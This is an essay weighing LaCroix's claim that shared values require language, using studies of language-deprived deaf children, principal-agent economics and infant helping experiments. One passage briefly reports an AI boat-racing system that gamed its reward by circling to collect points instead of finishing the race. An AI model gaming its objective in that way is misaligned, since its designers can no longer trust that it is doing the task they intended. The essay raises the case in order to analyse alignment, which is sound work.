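# Does learning values depend on language? The evidence from language deprivation

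## What language deprivation is and what it can test

Language deprivation is growing up without regular access to any full language, spoken or signed, during early childhood. It happens almost exclusively to deaf children, but deafness alone does not cause it, since deaf children whose parents sign learn language on much the same timetable as hearing children whose parents talk. Linguists and psychologists study language deprivation mainly to learn how early experience shapes the brain and how late a person can still learn a first language. It can also help test whether learning values depends on language. Most people learn what others approve of, and come to care about it, while surrounded by talk, so it is hard to tell whether the talk contributes. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment between agents, whether people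 or AI systems, meaning that their values are close enough for the stakes involved. Studying children who go for years without a language is one way to check this claim for people.

In *Deaf children’s early sign language access*, Gale and Martin (2026) define language deprivation as too little access to the community's languages for a child to acquire a first language on the typical timeline. They attribute it to the child's surroundings, not to the child. Their definition covers both a child who gets a first full language two years late and a child who gets none until the age of fourteen. The milder condition needs its own name, delayed language access, because researchers have studied it far more often and can use it to answer different questions.

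### How a child comes to have no language

Between 90 and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents with no experience of deafness or signing, according to *Language and Cognitive Development in Deaf Children* (Morgan, Figueroa and de Diego-Lázaro, 2026). These parents talk to their baby, but the baby perceives little of what they say. The baby could take in a signed language, but at first nobody in the home knows one. Signed languages such as American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language (BSL) are natural languages with their own grammars, and deaf children who see one from birth go through the same stages as hearing children learning to speak.

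The share of families who learn to sign depends on what counts as signing. In Gallaudet University's *Regional and National Summary Report of Data from the 2013-14 Annual Survey* (2014), which covers deaf and hard-of-hearing students in the United States, 22.9% of families signed regularly at home and 72.7% did not. Those figures include deaf parents, and only 13.2% of homes listed ASL among their regular languages. Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues (2016), in *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*, cite a figure of 5.8% for hearing parents who used ASL in 2009–10. Some families who don't use ASL use a manual code, which represents English word by word in signs. Humphries, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Deaf Children Need Rich Language Input from the Start*, know of no evidence that such codes can serve as a first language, so a child may see signing every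 day and still lack a full language.

Hearing aids and cochlear implants (surgically placed devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly) have greatly improved access to spoken language, but not for every deaf child. Morgan and colleagues report that most deaf children of school age now score within the average range on standard language tests, while about 30% have lasting difficulties. Humphries and colleagues stress that results vary enormously and that nobody can predict well which child will benefit. Both may be right, since a child can score within the average range and still trail hearing classmates. *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* notes that even when a device succeeds, a child whose family relies on speech alone goes without language until it starts working, which takes from a few months to a few years. *Adaptation and pilot testing of the Early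 Learning Outcome Measure* describes a South African sample of 29 deaf children in which the median age at confirmed diagnosis was 36 months and only two children had a signed language at home.

After that, families often delay signing. Humphries and colleagues describe parents who turn to it only when they can no longer deny that speech is failing. Many deaf children first have regular contact with a signed language when they enter a school for the deaf, and Henner and colleagues note that most deaf children of hearing parents who transfer to such schools appear to do so after age six.

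These children miss conversations between other people as well as talk addressed to them. *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* (Hall, Smith and colleagues, 2018) uses a survey that asked 211 deaf adults how often, as children, they had understood relatives talking to one another, for instance at the dinner table. Among those with hearing parents, 81% answered somewhere between "sometimes" and "never", compared with 19% of those with at least one deaf parent. The survey relies on memory and a single question, but the gap is very large. It matters for learning values because a child who cannot follow these conversations misses hearing relatives judge other people's behavior, such as a cousin's failure to repay a loan.

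None of this requires any impairment in the child's intelligence. In *Deaf children's non-verbal working memory is impacted by their language experience*, Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2015) gave 27 deaf signing children a reasoning test that uses patterns instead of words. They averaged 52 on a scale where the norm is 50. Many deaf children have conditions besides deafness (59% of students in the Gallaudet survey had none), so researchers usually try to exclude these children from their samples.

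*Effects of Early Language Deprivation on Brain Connectivity* (Cheng, Roth and colleagues, 2019) describes three cases of near-total deprivation. Carlos, Shawna and Martin (all pseudonyms) were otherwise healthy deaf people who spent childhood mostly at home with hearing relatives or guardians who did not sign. As children, they learned neither speech nor signing and could not read. Carlos began learning his first language at 13, in a group home for deaf teenagers, and Shawna began at 14 in the same home. Martin grew up in rural Mexico and had no schooling until he was 21, when he first learned some Mexican Sign Language. All three came to understand simple sentences in ASL but had trouble with complex ones, Martin even after thirty years of daily use.

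### The groups and what comparing them isolates

Deafness helps researchers separate the effects of language delay from those of wider cognitive difficulties. When a hearing child is slow to talk, the cause may be a wider difficulty that also slows reasoning or social understanding. Botting, Jones and colleagues (2016) observe in *Nonverbal Executive Function is Mediated by Language* that deaf children's language difficulties have a sensory rather than a cognitive basis.

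Studies usually compare several groups of deaf people with hearing children. Native signers have had a signed language from birth, usually from deaf parents. Late signers usually have hearing parents and first had regular contact with a signed language after early childhood. Other deaf children learn only speech, with hearing aids or implants that they may get early or late. Homesigners live where no signed language is available and have invented a system of gestures with their families.

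| Comparison | What differs | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Native signers and hearing children | Hearing, but not early access to language | Deafness itself matters |
| Late signers and native signers | Age at first full language, and usually whether the parents are deaf | Delay matters |
| Deaf children taught only speech and hearing children | Hearing, and how much language gets through | Either deafness or delay matters |
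| Children with early implants and with late implants | Age at which speech becomes audible | Delay matters, even with hearing parents |
| Homesigners and late signers | Whether the person has a full language at all | Having no language is worse than getting one late |

Marshall and colleagues tested memory in hearing children, deaf native signers and deaf children who had learned British Sign Language later, and stated beforehand what each hypothesis predicted. If performance depends on early language, native signers should do as well as hearing children, and both groups should do better than the later learners. If it depends on hearing, both deaf groups should do worse than the hearing children. If it depends on neither, all three groups should score alike. The results matched the first prediction on the two most demanding tasks. Although the study measured memory, the same predictions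 apply to any other ability, including understanding other people's minds or feeling guilt.

The weak point of the design is that native signers are few and differ from other deaf children in more than language. Marshall and colleagues found only eight, who averaged 62 on the reasoning test against 48 for the deaf children who had learned BSL later. They had to adjust for this gap of 1.4 standard deviations. Native signers also tend to have fewer additional medical conditions, according to the review *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*. And deaf parents know how to catch and hold a deaf child's gaze, so they get longer stretches of shared attention. When native signers outperform late signers, the reason may therefore be earlier language, better interaction with their parents, or both.

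Group labels also hide large differences between participants. The later learners in Marshall and colleagues' study were first exposed to BSL at ages from seven months to nine years, and a child who starts at seven months has little in common with Carlos. Most deaf children get some mixture of speech and signing, but studies seldom measure how much of each. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 studies and rated 49% of them at high risk of bias, often because they reported too little about their participants.

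### A false-belief task

Those 97 studies are about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know, believe and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. The standard test is a false-belief task, in which participants have to predict how someone who believes something untrue will act.

Leslie (2000) describes the best-known version. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the child has to take into account that Sally wants the marble and still believes it is where she left it. A child who considers only where the marble actually is will say the box.

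Most three-year-olds say the box. Children start to answer correctly, and to explain why, between about four and six, though in some experiments toddlers of one or two already behave as if they had some sense that people can be mistaken. Many children fail a harder version, about one person's false belief concerning another person's belief, until they are seven to nine. The task can be done with little language, because the experimenter acts the story out with dolls and the child points. That makes it convenient for testing deaf children, and partly explains why 78 of the 91 studies that Martín and colleagues could sort by the ability tested used a false-belief task. But Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story and remember both where the object was and where it is, so a wrong answer does not prove that the child has no idea of belief.

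Understanding what others believe helps children make moral judgments, but it doesn't ensure that they learn good values. A child who cannot tell what others believe will struggle to judge whether someone stole a coat or mistook it for their own. But a competent swindler would also pass false-belief tasks, because deceiving people requires understanding what they believe.

### Three things language might be needed for

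The swindler example shows why "learning values" is too broad to test as a single thing. It covers at least three accomplishments, and language might matter to one but not another.

Caring about others means being moved by someone's pain or wanting to help, with no rule in mind. A toddler who brings a blanket to a crying brother cares in this sense. Knowing a value means being able to say or predict what others approve of, whether or not one cares about it oneself. Internalizing a value means coming to act on it as one's own, in new situations and when nobody is watching. A boy who can list everything his grandmother disapproves of, and does all of it when she goes out, knows her values but has not internalized them.

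These abilities require different evidence. Researchers can observe comforting and helping without anyone speaking. They can test whether a child knows a value by asking, or by seeing whether the child expects a scolding. Internalization is hard to test because researchers have to see what a person does in an unfamiliar case when that person believes no one will find out. Theory of mind comes closest to knowledge of a value, because predicting approval requires inferring what other people think.

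### Necessary, helpful, or merely faster

Claims about language also differ in strength. The strongest is that language is necessary, so nobody acquires the ability in question without it. One clear case of an adult who has never had a language but leaves a neighbour's money alone when unwatched, for the neighbour's sake, would refute this. A weaker claim is that language helps, so without it fewer people acquire the ability, or they develop it less fully. Adults without a language who did as well as signers of similar age and schooling would count against this. The weakest claim is that language only speeds learning, and everyone eventually reaches the same level. Late signers who still lagged after decades of signing would count against this, as would homesigners who never acquired the ability. Children who learned language late but acquired the ability at the usual age would count against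 even the claim that language speeds learning.

If someone without language learns a value, language isn't necessary for learning it. But no number of failures can show that language is necessary, because people who lack a language nearly always lack other things too. Carlos had no schooling before he emigrated at 11, and Shawna's guardians kept her at home until she was 12. If either had shown no grasp of fairness, the cause could have been the lack of language or the lack of playmates. Successes can also be disputed when the person is a homesigner, who has no full language but does communicate with gestures. Someone who believes language is necessary may reply that the gestures were language enough. If they originally meant a full language, they have then conceded that it isn't necessary.

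Most studies concern people who learned a language late, because total deprivation is rare and those who experience it have usually begun to learn a language by the time researchers meet them, as Carlos, Shawna and Martin had. A late signer with a fine moral sense doesn't disprove the claim that language is necessary, since a late signer has a language. Studies of late signers can show whether an ability is missing while language is missing, whether it appears soon after language does, and whether late signers ever catch up. This is good evidence on whether language helps or only speeds up development, and indirect evidence on whether anyone could develop the ability without language.

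The evidence also covers a narrow age range. Of the 97 studies that Martín and colleagues reviewed, only three included children under three, the age when concern for others first appears, and only one followed the same children over time.

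## The argument that shared values require language

LaCroix, who teaches philosophy at Durham University, came to the claim through AI. Engineers who want an AI system to behave well mostly try to give it the right goals. LaCroix thinks they overlook how people come to share goals, which is largely by talking. He made the case in a 2022 draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, and in a revised version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted, *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024). In both he claims that language is necessary for robust value alignment. He does not think it is enough, since people who share a language often disagree about values. He has two arguments, and the longer one comes from economics.

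### Delegation and private information

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows things the principal does not or wants different things. A landlord who hires a caretaker faces this problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it with the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers want. In theory, a principal can solve the principal-agent problem with a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. The paper gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which seems complete but doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane wipes out the pea crop.

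LaCroix blames failures of delegation more on private information than on conflicting values. He relies on the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who showed that a principal who knows everything the agent knows can offer a contract that makes the desired action the agent's best option, whatever the agent would rather do. For example, a restaurant owner who could see every bottle leave the cellar would not need to rely on the waiters' honesty to prevent theft. Conflicting values alone are therefore not enough to cause a problem.

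A small game shows that they are not necessary either. One player picks a number and the other has to guess it. If the guess is right, both win the same prize. The players want exactly the same thing, yet the guesser will usually fail, because only one of them knows the number. In the 2022 draft LaCroix crosses the two factors in a table, which comes to this:

| | Both know the same things | One knows something the other does not |
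|---|---|---|
| Same values | No problem | The agent may mean well and still do the wrong thing |
| Different values | No problem in theory, because a contract can make the desired action pay | The agent may do the wrong thing and get away with it |

Private information takes several forms. A job applicant knows more about their own skills than the employer does. A driver with good insurance can take risks that the insurer never sees. Sometimes both parties know the truth but neither can prove it to a court, so the agent can misrepresent what happened.

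From here the draft reaches its conclusion in seven steps:

1. Value alignment is a principal-agent problem.
2. Principal-agent problems arise from differences in information rather than from differences in values as such.
3. So value alignment is mainly a problem of information.
4. Solving it therefore takes some means of passing information between the parties.
5. The more complex the missing information, the more powerful that means has to be.
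6. Language is uniquely powerful, because it can convey information in as much detail as anyone likes.
7. So robust value alignment requires language.

The accepted version states only three premises, but the reasoning is the same. LaCroix traces the power of language to compositionality. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, so speakers can express things nobody has said before. Biologists who compare human and animal communication largely agree that language is special in this respect. According to the review *Utterance evolution*, it is the only known natural system that can keep expanding the range of messages it carries.

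The argument depends heavily on the word "robust", which the draft defines relative to the stakes. A couple raising a child need to agree on far more than colleagues who share an office kitchen. The accepted version has no such definition, but it contrasts simple values, which LaCroix thinks simple signals can align, with the values of complex agents in complex surroundings. More recently, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as always a matter of degree and relative to somebody, and asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

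### Objectives fixed in advance

The other argument starts from a failure in the history of AI. Early programmers wrote every rule by hand. This worked for simple tasks, but each new factor multiplied the number of situations the rules had to cover, and writing them all soon became hopeless. Machine learning succeeded where this failed because systems could learn from data much of what nobody knew how to write down.

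LaCroix points out that only the behavior became flexible. Programmers still decide beforehand what the system should maximize or minimize, and write it as a formula called an objective function. The formula is a stand-in for what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system learned to score more by circling than by finishing the race.

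LaCroix expects fixed objectives to fail as fixed rules did. People's values are complicated and change over time, so a system needs a way to find out what they are now. He thinks language is the only adequate way to do this, because many different motives can explain the same behavior, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to observe enough behavior to tell them apart.

I find the diagnosis more convincing than the remedy.

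Learning systems moved beyond rigid rules by learning from examples what people could not put into words. LaCroix himself had made this point with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020). If examples can convey how to recognize a face when instructions cannot, they might also convey how to treat a guest. LaCroix gives good reasons to want objectives that can change, but the analogy does not show that only language can change them. It is also unclear how far the analogy applies to children, since nobody writes down their aims in advance and their parents can redirect them with a frown.

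### The evidence from people

LaCroix's evidence about human beings begins with children, an example he takes from the writer Brian Christian. Parents have always had children who are as intelligent as they are and whom they cannot fully control, yet enough of those children come to share enough of their parents' values for societies to continue. LaCroix takes this as proof that alignment between intelligent agents is possible, and he thinks language is part of the reason it succeeds.

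He then draws on the philosophers Ronald Planer and Kim Sterelny, who argue that our ancestors' communication grew more complex as their cooperation did. Some kinds of cooperation last only if people know how others have behaved, which usually means hearing about things they did not see. Language also lets each generation pass on what it has learned, so small improvements to norms and skills can build up over centuries.

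This evidence concerns whole populations, and what a population needs may differ from what each member needs. A village might need language to develop and maintain its rules of inheritance, but a villager without language could still learn to respect those rules by watching what happens when somebody dies. Language-deprived children are in much the same position, because the people around them have a language and the customs it helped to build.

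LaCroix's evidence on theory of mind does concern individuals. In a footnote, he cites research linking it to language in young children and draws three conclusions: that children seem to need language to express concepts about their own feelings, that talk reveals far more about other people's thoughts than gaze or gesture can, and that language helps children explain what people do in terms of what they believe. In the main text he goes further, writing that people can understand one another's intentions "precisely because" they can communicate linguistically. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that toddlers help adults before they can say much. He also describes the connection between language and theory of mind as running in both directions, so a correlation between them doesn't show how much language contributes to theory of mind. Understanding people also falls well short of sharing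 their values, since a swindler can pass every false-belief task.

Neither version examines studies of language deprivation in its discussion of human evidence. The accepted version cites two works on theory of mind in deaf children, but only in a list of references and without describing their results. LaCroix writes that other researchers neglected language because human linguistic capacity "comes hardwired", so people take its contribution for granted. This makes the omission surprising, because the capacity may be inborn but no particular language is. Carlos presumably had the capacity throughout his years without a language, so someone like him in those years would be the most likely person who could show that people can share values without language.

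### Ten numbers and a thousand cases

The number-guessing game is a way to test how much communication a gap in information requires. If the number lies between one and ten, the player who picked it can hold up that many fingers. Ten simple signals cover every case, and the players need no grammar. LaCroix can accept this, since he allows that simple signals are enough for simple problems.

Suppose the first player picks an object instead, and objects vary in color, shape and size, with ten possibilities for each. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different objects, so players who use a separate signal for each have to learn 1,000 signals. If they can combine words for colors, shapes and sizes, they need only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 words. With six features instead of three, they would need a million separate signals or 60 combinable words. In general, *k* features with *n* possibilities each require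 *nᵏ* separate signals but only *k* × *n* combinable words.

This strengthens LaCroix's argument considerably. A toddler can learn sixty words, but nobody could memorize a million signals. Separate signals would still work in principle, so the calculation is about efficiency. But human memory and lifespans are limited, so a large enough difference in efficiency makes the more efficient system necessary in practice.

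But the calculation shows a need for combination, which is much less than language. The thirty words require no grammar, because the listener only has to add their meanings together. A person with no language could point to something red, draw a circle in the air and hold their hands a foot apart. In the draft, LaCroix himself distinguishes trivial compositionality from the linguistic kind, in which one part can change what another contributes, as "not" and "if" do. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* lists several monkeys, birds and whales among the animals reported to join signals into longer sequences. The study *Bat vocal sequences enhance contextual information independently of syllable order* discusses a hypothesis that animals do this because adding new sounds eventually becomes less efficient than combining old ones. This is the same reasoning as in the example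 of the thousand objects, and it applies to animals without language.

*The evolution of language by sexual selection* proposes that early humans could have conveyed endlessly many meanings without grammar, by taking turns saying single words. One person says "pass", the other asks "what?", and the first answers "eggs". On this account, grammar came later, to speed up communication. The proposal is speculative, and people who exchange learned words already have a good part of a language. Still, it shows that having unlimited possible messages does not establish a need for grammar if speakers have time to go back and forth.

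LaCroix's argument is strongest for values with more complex content. One example is a rule that you return a borrowed goat after the harvest unless its owner has died, in which case it goes to the owner's daughter. This rule involves a future date, an exception and a person who may be absent, all of which are hard to point at. A child might still learn it by watching people lend and return goats for twenty years and making some mistakes. Whether children can actually learn such rules by watching is a question about children, so counting signals can't answer it.

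### Private information without talk

Missing information also does not always have to be communicated, because economists know ways to make private information harmless without anyone revealing it. In one case that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, only the agent knows what a project will cost. The principal can sell the whole project to the agent for a lump sum. Because the agent then keeps all the returns, it has every incentive to make the best decisions, even though the principal never learns the cost. This works only if the agent can afford the price and does not mind the risk.

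In other cases people do convey information, but through their actions rather than words. An employer who cannot tell which applicants are able may offer higher pay to those with more education. If education is sufficiently harder for less able people, the able applicants will get more of it and the others will not. Asking applicants whether they are able would be useless, because anyone can say yes. Talk works best when nobody has a reason to lie, as in the number-guessing game, and worst when values conflict and one side has something to hide, which is when alignment is most needed.

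LaCroix could reasonably answer that the parties needed a language to agree on the sale or the pay scale. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise think that contracts depend, at a minimum, on a shared language and some way of enforcing them. But this answer makes language a background condition for contracts and no longer the source of the missing information.

In his 2026 paper, LaCroix also gives up part of the premise that information is the main source of trouble. Human agents bring their own values to a job, whereas an AI system has only the objectives that people give it, and nobody can specify those completely. He therefore accepts that mistaken objectives can by themselves cause misalignment in AI, but he keeps his earlier view about people. In the book review *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, Nyrup (2026) doubts the comparison between human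 agents and AI for another reason. Human agents usually know more than their principals about their own abilities and conduct, but an AI system may have no such knowledge of itself. Both points weaken the argument about AI without affecting the argument about people.

### Good conduct without shared values

The human half of the argument also has a problem, because a contract can change an agent's conduct without changing his values. In LaCroix's table, people with different values who know all the same things have no alignment problem, since a good enough contract will keep the agent in line. But the waiter under constant watch, who hands over every bottle as the owner wants, would still take one if he could.

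Whether someone cares about a value or only complies with it may not matter for a contract, but it matters a great deal for moral learning. The boy who misbehaves when his grandmother is away would behave perfectly if she could watch him every minute, but she would have no way to tell whether he had begun to care. The guessing game doesn't show how someone begins to care either, because both players want the prize from the start. Telling the guesser the number changes what he knows but not what he wants. The first argument therefore bears mainly on knowing a value. The principal-agent model takes the agent's preferences as given, so it explains little about where they come from.

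Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference with a woman whose contract pays her for every box she carries across a room. When there is a vase in her path, she walks around it, even though the contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job, face criticism or feel guilty. Nearly all the penalties other than guilt depend on somebody finding out, but to avoid guilt she would walk around the vase even in an empty building. So once a person has internalized a value, the principal no longer needs to see what they do. Shared values and information can each make up for a lack of the other.

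The same example supports LaCroix's argument in one respect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think people fill the gaps in their contracts by consulting their society's norms, some of which emerge from repeated interaction and discussion. If the box carrier learned about other people's property by talking, language contributed to her guilt. But this is a claim about how children develop, so it needs evidence about children.

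A contract also influences only agents who care about what it offers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises this concern about machines, since it is unclear how a fine or a snub would affect an AI agent. The problem is less obvious in people because almost everyone wants money and company. The contract depends on those existing wants and does not create them.

LaCroix can reply that complete contracts exist only in theory, which *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) confirms for AI systems, and that the principal's objectives keep shifting anyway. Real principals have to keep explaining what they want, so even outward good conduct depends on language. This is a strong reply for an employer with complicated and changing wishes, but it still concerns conduct rather than values. He can also say that people need language to internalize values, perhaps because a child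 has to hear the reasons for a rule before adopting it. That may well be true, but the economics provides no support for it.

LaCroix can instead retreat to a weaker claim, which he writes that his arguments at least make plausible, that language is "highly valuable" for aligning values. In Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), an interview about his book, he lists the role of language alongside benchmarking among practical ways to reduce misalignment. The weaker claim survives all the objections above, and the thousand objects directly support it. But it is less striking than the original claim, which implied that no amount of work on incentives or training could get around the absence of language. If language is only very useful, something else might do instead.

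### What could refute the claim

Even finding an adult without a language who left a neighbor's money alone for the right reasons might not settle the matter. A defender of the strong claim could reply that leaving money alone is simple, so the alignment was not robust, and could say the same about further cases. Because the meaning of "robust" varies with the stakes, the claim can be refuted only if somebody fixes the stakes before looking at the evidence.

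The draft's definition also fits poorly with its argument. It measures robustness by stakes, but the seven steps depend on how complex the missing information is, which doesn't always rise with the stakes. For example, not letting a baby drown matters enormously, yet a person can grasp it without much explanation. Someone without a language who reliably protected a baby, out of concern for the baby, would have values close enough to ours for very high stakes, and so would be a counterexample by the draft's own definition.

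LaCroix could object that looking after a baby takes more than one simple rule, because babies get into situations nobody foresaw. That is a fair point, and it suggests a better definition of a "robust" value, as one that still guides a person in unfamiliar cases. Researchers could test for this by choosing a value and some new situations in advance. They would also have to say whose values count as the standard, since LaCroix now holds that alignment is always relative to someone. For a deaf child in a hearing home, the obvious standard is the family's values, and the researchers would have to observe what the child does when the family is out of the room.

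## The argument that moral concern comes before language

The main rival to LaCroix's claim is the view that moral concern comes before language. On this view, children care about other people and expect partners to stick to a shared way of doing things before they can talk about either. Both tendencies grow out of social motives and shared activity, and language later extends them to absent people, exceptions and general principles. The view is therefore compatible with the idea that teaching a complicated rule requires language.

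*The moral psychology of obligation* (2020), by the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello, explains how a sense of duty could arise from cooperation. Suppose two people are carrying a piano downstairs, each depending on the other. If one feels like letting go, he also feels pressure to hold on, because he belongs to the pair and wants to remain someone others can work with. Tomasello thinks people feel the same pressure as obligation when it extends to a whole cultural group. The two carriers hardly need to speak. If he is right, children can start to internalize values by taking part in shared activities, a possibility that the principal-agent model leaves out.

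### Helping without being asked

The best-known evidence comes from toddlers who help strangers. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 children aged 18 months, who could say little or nothing. A man they had just met got into difficulty in ten ways. For example, he dropped a marker and could not reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In another task, he dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and groped for it, unaware of a flap in the side. Each time, he looked only at the object for ten seconds, then also looked at the child for ten more before saying something like "My marker!" He never asked for help or praised anyone for giving it.

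Each task also had a version in which the man needed no help. In one, for example, he threw the marker down on purpose. Each child saw five tasks in one version and five in the other. In six of the ten tasks, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed it. All but two of the 24 children helped at least once, and they took about five seconds on average to do so. 84% of the helpful acts came before the man had looked at the child or spoken, so the children were not simply obeying a request.

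Warneken and Tomasello (2007), in *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age*, repeated those six tasks with 24 younger children. Eighteen helped at least once, but on average they helped in only 28% of the trials where the man needed it. They helped reliably only when he was reaching for something, where his outstretched arm made the goal obvious. In the box task, some children repeated the man's mistake and felt for the spoon through the hole. Many of these children may have been willing to help but not understood what he was trying to do.

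Children outside Germany do this too. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that children in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help without being asked in their second year, though at different rates. Toddlers don't seem to help for a reward. According to the review *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, rewarding them for helping makes them less helpful.

Some infants even pass on information. In *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners* (Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2008), one-year-olds pointed things out to an adult and took account of what the adult already knew. This shows that children can want to tell someone something they don't know before they have the words for it, though LaCroix would fairly call this simple communication that solves a simple problem.

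### Comforting and sharing

Comforting someone is closer to moral concern than picking up a marker. Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (1992) reported that children begin to comfort others and share with them between their first and second birthdays, and do so more often and in more ways as the year goes on. LaCroix cites these findings in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*. *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011) describes how 37 infants reacted to their mothers pretending to be in distress and to a video of an upset child. The infants showed modest signs of concern before they were one, but rarely acted on it until their second year.

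Toddlers are less likely to comfort than to help, at least with strangers. When Dunfield and colleagues (2011) had an adult pretend to hurt her knee, neither 18-month-olds nor two-year-olds comforted her. A few sucked their thumbs or touched their own knees, which suggests that her pain upset them and they were soothing themselves.

Early concern may be learned rather than inborn. LMU's *Developmental psychology* (2024), a press release from the university in Munich, describes a study that followed infants and their mothers and found concern for another person's distress at 18 months. How sensitively the parents responded to the child mattered. Markus Paulus, who led the study with Tamara Becher, concludes that children learn concern from caregivers who show it to them. This still favors the view that concern comes before language, since a parent can soothe a baby without words by rocking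 it. But sensitive parents may also talk to their babies more, so the finding does not rule out that language contributes.

### Infants and helpful characters

Evidence from the first year would be more useful, because younger infants understand far fewer words. In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues seemed to find such evidence. They showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the infants could choose between the helper and the hinderer, most reached for the helper.

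The finding has not replicated well. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. In the largest replication attempt, Lucca and colleagues combined results from 37 laboratories and found that about 49% of the infants who saw the hill scene chose the helper.

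*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists that result among several failures but reports a success with a different scene, which involved a ball. The study measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for, and it suggests that looking may be the more sensitive measure. That may be so, but people also stare at things they dislike. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of a decade of joint projects between laboratories, concludes that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods with infants. For now, the claim that babies prefer helpful characters is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

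The rival view does not depend on that claim, but without it has no evidence from the youngest children. The remaining evidence comes mostly from toddlers between one and two, who already understand some words and have heard people talk all their lives. Warneken and Tomasello reply that 18-month-olds are too young to have had much spoken encouragement to help, and that the tasks and the man were new to them. This makes it unlikely that anyone had taught them what to do, but it does not show what they would have been like if nobody had ever talked to them.

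### Chimpanzees

Evidence from chimpanzees can help with this difficulty because they have no language of their own. The 2006 study included three young chimpanzees raised by people. When a familiar caretaker was reaching for something, each chimpanzee fetched it between five and ten times out of a possible 13, but no more than three times when she did not need it. They did not reliably help with the other kinds of task.

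LaCroix's draft cites that study in a footnote but says there is little evidence of such helping in chimpanzees, and that they are more likely to help when no food is involved and the one in need is not another chimpanzee. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found more evidence of helping than this suggests, in chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The commentary *With a Little Help from a Friend* describes how a person the chimpanzees barely knew reached through the bars for a stick that only the ape could get. The chimpanzees handed it over about as often as 18-month-old children did, whether or not they got a reward, and they kept helping when it took more effort. In a third experiment, they used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. A more recent review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative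 and developmental literature*, also concludes that chimpanzees perform much as children do in similar tests of helping.

So an animal can help others, including strangers, without having a language. LaCroix could accept this and point out that no chimpanzee community has anything like a human moral code, which he takes as a sign of what language adds. But Tomasello thinks chimpanzees also lack much of the human ability to form joint goals and build on shared knowledge. If norms come from that ability, chimpanzees would have no moral code even if language contributed nothing. Comparing species therefore cannot identify what morality requires beyond helping.

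### From helping to norms

Helping someone also doesn't show that a child has a value. A toddler who hands a stranger his marker might just as readily help someone do harm. Toddlers may not be responding to need, either. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that preschoolers, but not infants, help needy people selectively. The same paper points out that a man who drops a marker and reaches for it not only needs help but is also more interested in the marker than a man who throws it away. Some researchers therefore suspect that infants mainly want to join in or do what an adult seems to be asking. In the helping experiments, the person in need could always see what the child did, so the results cannot show how children behave unobserved.

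Correcting someone else's mistake comes closer to understanding norms, because the child treats an action as wrong even though it does the child no harm. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested this with invented games. In one, called "daxing," players used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult who taught the game also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. Then a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control version, the adult had presented both methods as equally acceptable, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

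The study included 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. Both groups objected more often when tipping the board was a mistake. The three-year-olds often phrased their objections as rules, such as "It does not go like this!", while the two-year-olds mostly gave orders. In another experiment with three-year-olds, Max announced either that he would join a game or that he would rather build with the blocks, and then built with them. Children protested more when he had said he would join the game, so they seemed to understand that the rules apply only to people who are playing.

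Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-month-old infants correct non-conforming actions by others*, found something similar in much younger children. An adult taught toddlers a simple action, either as the way "we" do it or without that suggestion. When a puppet then did it differently, toddlers who had learned it as the shared way intervened more. Schmidt and colleagues think these children have expectations of a particular partner, which only later become a rule for everybody.

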